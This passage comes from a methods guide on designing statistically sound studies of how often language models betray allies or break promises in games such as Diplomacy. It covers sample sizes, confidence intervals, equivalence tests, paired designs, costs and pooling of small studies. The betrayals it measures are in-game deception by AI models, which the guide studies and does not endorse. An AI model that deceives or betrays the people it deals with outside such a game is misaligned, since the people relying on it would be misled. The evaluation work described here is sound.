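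Duffy and colleagues ran eight games per model. If each game had 30 promises, the study had about a 44% chance of detecting the difference at a within-game correlation of 0.1, and about a 21% chance at 0.3.

### Small samples and rare betrayals

The usual 95% interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for large samples. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Few studies of long games will ever have that many games. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small datasets with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results per dataset, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer results. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also gave intervals that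 were too narrow.

Two alternatives did much better. The Wilson interval includes the true rates that are compatible with the observed count, using the standard error that each rate would imply. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updating on the results. The main simulations drew the true rates from this same flat distribution, which gives the Bayesian method an advantage. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the usual one.

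If a model betrays an ally in 3 of 20 games, the usual interval runs from −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 5% to 36%. If the model betrays nobody in 20 games, the usual interval contains only 0%, even though 20 games can't show that the model would never betray an ally. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both extend to about 16%.

The limit of 14% given earlier for this case answers a slightly different question. For *n* games without a betrayal, it is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of such a result, falls to 5%:

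*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Games without a betrayal | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

This limit is lower than 16% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, which makes sense when the only question is how high the rate could be.

The formula should count only games where a betrayal was possible. If the model had an ally worth attacking in just 8 of the 20 games, its betrayal rate in such games could still be as high as 31%. A model that keeps all 600 promises it makes in 20 games appears to break fewer than 0.5% of its promises, but that limit is valid only if the promises are independent. With no broken promises in the data, researchers can't estimate how strongly betrayals cluster within games, so they should report the limit per game.

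Comparing two low rates takes even more games. Distinguishing a model that betrays an ally in 2% of games from one that does so in 5% requires about 585 games per model.

### Comparing many models

Seven models make 21 pairs. If all seven are equally treacherous and researchers test every pair at the 5% level, the chance that at least one pair will differ significantly is about 44%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 60% then takes about 180 games per model instead of 95. Comparing six models with one chosen baseline requires only six tests and about 145 games per model.

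Testing each of the seven models as the focal player in 180 games would take 1,260 games. If all seven played in every game, 180 games would be enough, but every seat would need an expensive model, not just the focal one. If every model cost as much as o3 did in 2025, either design would cost about $15,000 to $16,000. The shared games would also show only how the seven models treat each other, and the models' results within a game would not be independent.

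Ranking models exaggerates the differences between them, even when no significance tests are run. Suppose all seven models have the same 40% chance of betraying an ally in any game, and each plays 20 games. On average, the highest observed betrayal rate will be about 55% and the lowest about 25%. This gap is due entirely to chance, so it is not evidence that the two models differ in character.

### Showing that two models are alike

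Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they behave alike. To show that, researchers must first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, for example 10 percentage points. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10 points. This check, called an equivalence test, usually uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

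If both models betray an ally in exactly 40% of games, an equivalence test needs about 410 games per model for 80% power with a margin of 10 points, and about 105 with a margin of 20 points. Showing that two models' betrayal rates differ by less than a given margin takes slightly more games than detecting a difference of that size.

In the Eurogame study by Zhang and colleagues, the interval for the difference between GPT-5.6-Sol's two harnesses ran from about −9 to 9 points. This is good evidence against a 15-point effect but does not rule out a 5-point one. If the two harnesses are equally good, showing that they are within 5 points of each other would take about 860 appearances with each harness, and each had only 120.

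### A complete design for two models

Official guidance on testing AI systems does not yet settle how to design a study like this. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For more detail, it refers readers to other documents, including a protocol from the evaluation group METR and a draft on automated benchmarks from the American standards agency NIST, which requested comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The following design for full-press Diplomacy combines the methods from earlier sections to test whether model A breaks alliances more often than model B.

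The researchers publish these decisions before the first game that counts:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Alliance | The focal player and another player promise not to attack each other, and neither does so for two turns |
| Betrayal | The focal player orders or supports an attack on its ally without the ally's consent and without first ending the alliance |
| Main measure | Whether the focal player betrays its first ally within ten turns of the alliance meeting the definition |
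| Difference to detect | 20 percentage points, such as 40% against 60% |
| Number of games | 105 per model |
| Exclusions | Games that crash before the result is known, and games where the focal player forms no alliance |
| Other measures | Broken promises of each type, and the final score, all labeled as secondary |

Using only the first alliance in each game discards data, but it gives one yes-or-no result per game, so the researchers don't need to guess an intraclass correlation. The ten-turn window gives both models the same amount of time to betray their ally, even if one tends to survive longer. Most failed orders become holds, so counting attacks but not missing support keeps them from being recorded as betrayals.

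Excluding games without an alliance could still bias the comparison. If A forms an alliance in 95% of games and B in only 70%, B's remaining games may be the ones with especially friendly neighbors. The researchers should therefore report how many games they excluded for each model, and how the result changes if they count those games as having no betrayal.

#### The pilot

Before the main study, each model plays 21 pilot games. These show how often alliances form, how many games crash, and whether people can apply the definitions consistently. They also give a first estimate of how strongly promises cluster within games, which the researchers need for the secondary measures.

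*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well a pilot predicts this kind of clustering. One test used arithmetic problems made from templates, with several versions of each problem. Scores based on 100 problems varied more than three times as much when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100. A pilot with 15 source questions usually predicted this increase to within about 16%. With six questions, the prediction could be 38% too low. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources, which in Diplomacy would mean at least 15 games.

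Even 21 games give only a rough estimate of the correlation. With 30 promises per game and an estimate of 0.10, the 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. Telling 35% from 51% could then take anywhere from 9 to 29 games per model, so it would be safer to plan for 29.

Earlier studies can sometimes replace a pilot. For a coding benchmark, Qiu found that published results from three earlier systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one. But clustering differed widely among the systems, and Qiu warns that an estimate from one model may not apply to another. Logs from old Diplomacy games are therefore a good starting point if they come from similar models in the same harness.

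Researchers shouldn't use a pilot of 21 games per model to decide how large a difference the main study should look for, because the difference observed in the pilot could easily be 30 percentage points too high or too low. If they change a definition or a prompt after the pilot, they also have to leave the pilot games out of the final results.

#### The schedule

The other six players in each game come from one of three pools: small open-weight models, medium-sized models, and models about as strong as A and B. With seven seats, this makes 21 combinations of seat and pool. For each combination, the researchers draw five opponent lineups at random, which gives 105 setups. A and B each play every setup once, so the study has 105 pairs of games, or 210 games. If the maps are random, as in Civilization, both games in a pair would also use the same map seed.

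The formula required 95 games per model, and the schedule includes enough extra games to allow for losing about 10%. The researchers play all 210 games in random order in case a provider updates one of the models partway through.

Researchers also need to decide when to look at the results. If they test for a difference after every 21 pairs, five times in all, and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. To keep the risk at 5%, they can either wait until all the games have finished or use a stricter threshold, about *p* < 0.016, for each of the five tests.

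#### Labeling

Two people read the messages from each game and decide when the first alliance began and whether either player ended it. They read the games in random order, without knowing which model is playing. They judge each turn before seeing its orders, so that a later attack doesn't influence how they interpret an ambiguous promise. A program then searches the orders for attacks on the ally. Some readers may recognize a model from its writing style, so the researchers should ask them afterward to guess the model, and should report how often they were right.

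If each person spends 20 minutes on a game, the labeling takes 140 hours, but it keeps model judges from affecting the main result. The secondary measures involve thousands of promises and would still need a model judge, along with a sample of human labels for each model.

#### The analysis

Since A and B play the same setups, the simplest analysis compares them pair by pair. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this kind of data. It ignores the pairs in which both models betrayed their ally or neither did, and uses only those in which the models differed. If A alone betrayed its ally in *a* pairs and B alone in *b* pairs, the test calculates

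(|*a* − *b*| − 1)²/(*a* + *b*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose both games produced a result in 85 of the 105 pairs. A betrayed its first ally in 51 of those games (60%) and B in 34 (40%). Both did so in 21 pairs, A alone in 30 and B alone in 13. The formula gives 16²/43 = 5.95 (*p* = 0.015). The estimated difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 35. This shows that A betrays its first ally more often than B in these conditions, but the difference could be small or very large.

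McNemar's test discards every pair with a missing game. A mixed model can use the remaining game from such a pair. It is a regression that estimates some effects individually and treats others as random draws from a larger population. In this design, if *p* is the chance of a betrayal in a particular game,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + model + seat + pool + setup.

The setup term is random because the 105 lineups are a sample of those the researchers could have drawn. The model term measures the difference between A and B, which the researchers should convert back into percentage points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe this approach for ordinary benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, which published the work, reports that the approach measures uncertainty more efficiently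 than methods without a regression.

For broken promises, the researchers can use the bootstrap if they resample whole setups, with all their promises, rather than individual promises. Han and colleagues similarly resampled whole pairs of players in their prisoner's dilemma study because the ten rounds of a game were strongly related. This works only with enough groups. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. A study with 105 setups should therefore have enough groups, but eight games would be too few. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, implements standard methods for both paired and grouped results.

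The study supports only weak conclusions about each of the three opponent pools separately. Each pool has 35 pairs of games, so the interval around the difference between A and B within one pool would extend about 23 points either way. If A seems more treacherous than B against weak opponents but not strong ones, that is a hypothesis to test in another study.

#### The price

In model fees, the design costs the following at the 2025 prices for a Diplomacy game with o3 in one seat ($12.50) or in all seven ($83):

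| True rates | Pilot games | Main games | At $12.50 per game | At $83 per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 42 | 210 | $3,150 | $20,900 |
| 40% and 50% | 42 | 882 | $11,550 | $76,700 |

The lower price is possible only if all three pools consist of small models. Three pools at different strengths would cost something in between.

Researchers who need only the main measure can save most of this money by stopping each game when the ten-turn window closes. If the first alliance meets the definition by the fourth turn, the game stops by turn 14 of 50. The prompts should still give 1925 as the final year, so that the models don't play as if the game were about to end.

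### What a small budget can support

At $12.50 per game, $500 pays for 40 games, or 20 for each of two models. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, this study has about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. A typical result would be a difference of 20 points with an interval from −10 to 50. Researchers can honestly publish that result, and it would at least rule out the most extreme differences.

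The same 40 games could easily show that a behavior is possible, such as a model attacking an ally it has just promised to protect. They could also detect a very large difference between models. If model A betrays an ally in 10% of games and model B does so in 60%, fewer than 20 games per model are enough to detect it, even with Fisher's exact test.

For smaller differences, saved-position replay is a better use of the money. Miller's general version of the sample-size formula shows how to divide the replays among positions. The smallest difference that the study can reliably detect is

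δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of positions and *K* is the number of times each model replays each one. The variances σ²_A and σ²_B describe how much the models' choices vary from replay to replay, and ω² describes how much the true difference between the models varies from position to position.

Suppose that ω is 15 percentage points and that σ²_A and σ²_B are both 0.21, which a pilot could check. If each model plays ten replays from each of 40 positions, the 800 replays use about as much text as ten full games. The study can then detect a difference of about 11 points between the models. Detecting the same difference with full games would take hundreds of them. Unlimited replays of the same 40 positions would lower the detectable difference only to about 7 points, so additional money is better spent on new positions.

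A study that tests models A and B on positions taken from other games can show which model is more likely to attack an ally in the next turn. It can't show whether A gets into such positions more often than B, or whether A chooses allies it will never need to attack.

### The case for small exploratory studies

Researchers still have good reasons to publish small studies. They are faster to run, which matters because new models come out every few months and playing 210 games of Civilization VI one after another would take 18 to 70 days on one computer. A small study can also reveal software faults and show which measures are worth collecting, and a university group may not be able to afford a larger one.

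Some findings don't need a large sample. Andrews and colleagues report that in 8 of 20 defeats that the models could have seen coming, the model did not check its rivals' progress toward victory in the last 20 turns of the game. The Wilson interval for this share runs from 22% to 61%. Even failing to check in 22% of such defeats would be a serious weakness in an agent instructed to check regularly, and the finding doesn't depend on which model is best.

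Small studies are much less reliable when they compare models. If the true rates of betrayal are 40% and 50%, a study with 20 games per model has only about a 10% chance of reaching significance. The observed difference would have to be about 31 points, three times the true one. About one in 20 of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. If journals and news sites mostly report significant differences, readers will see large differences between models that are in fact similar.

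Pooling small studies can solve this problem. If five groups each play 20 games per model, together they have 100 games per model, enough to distinguish a 40% betrayal rate from a 60% one. But the groups have to use the same definitions, harness and opponents, and publish every game, including those from studies that found no effect. A shared protocol would also address much of the concern about speed, because a group could rerun it on a new model without designing another study. *MINDGAMES* already provides such a protocol for four shorter games. However, its minimum of 50 games for Secret Mafia would measure a 40% betrayal rate only to within about 14 points, so two or three groups would have to combine their results to compare models.
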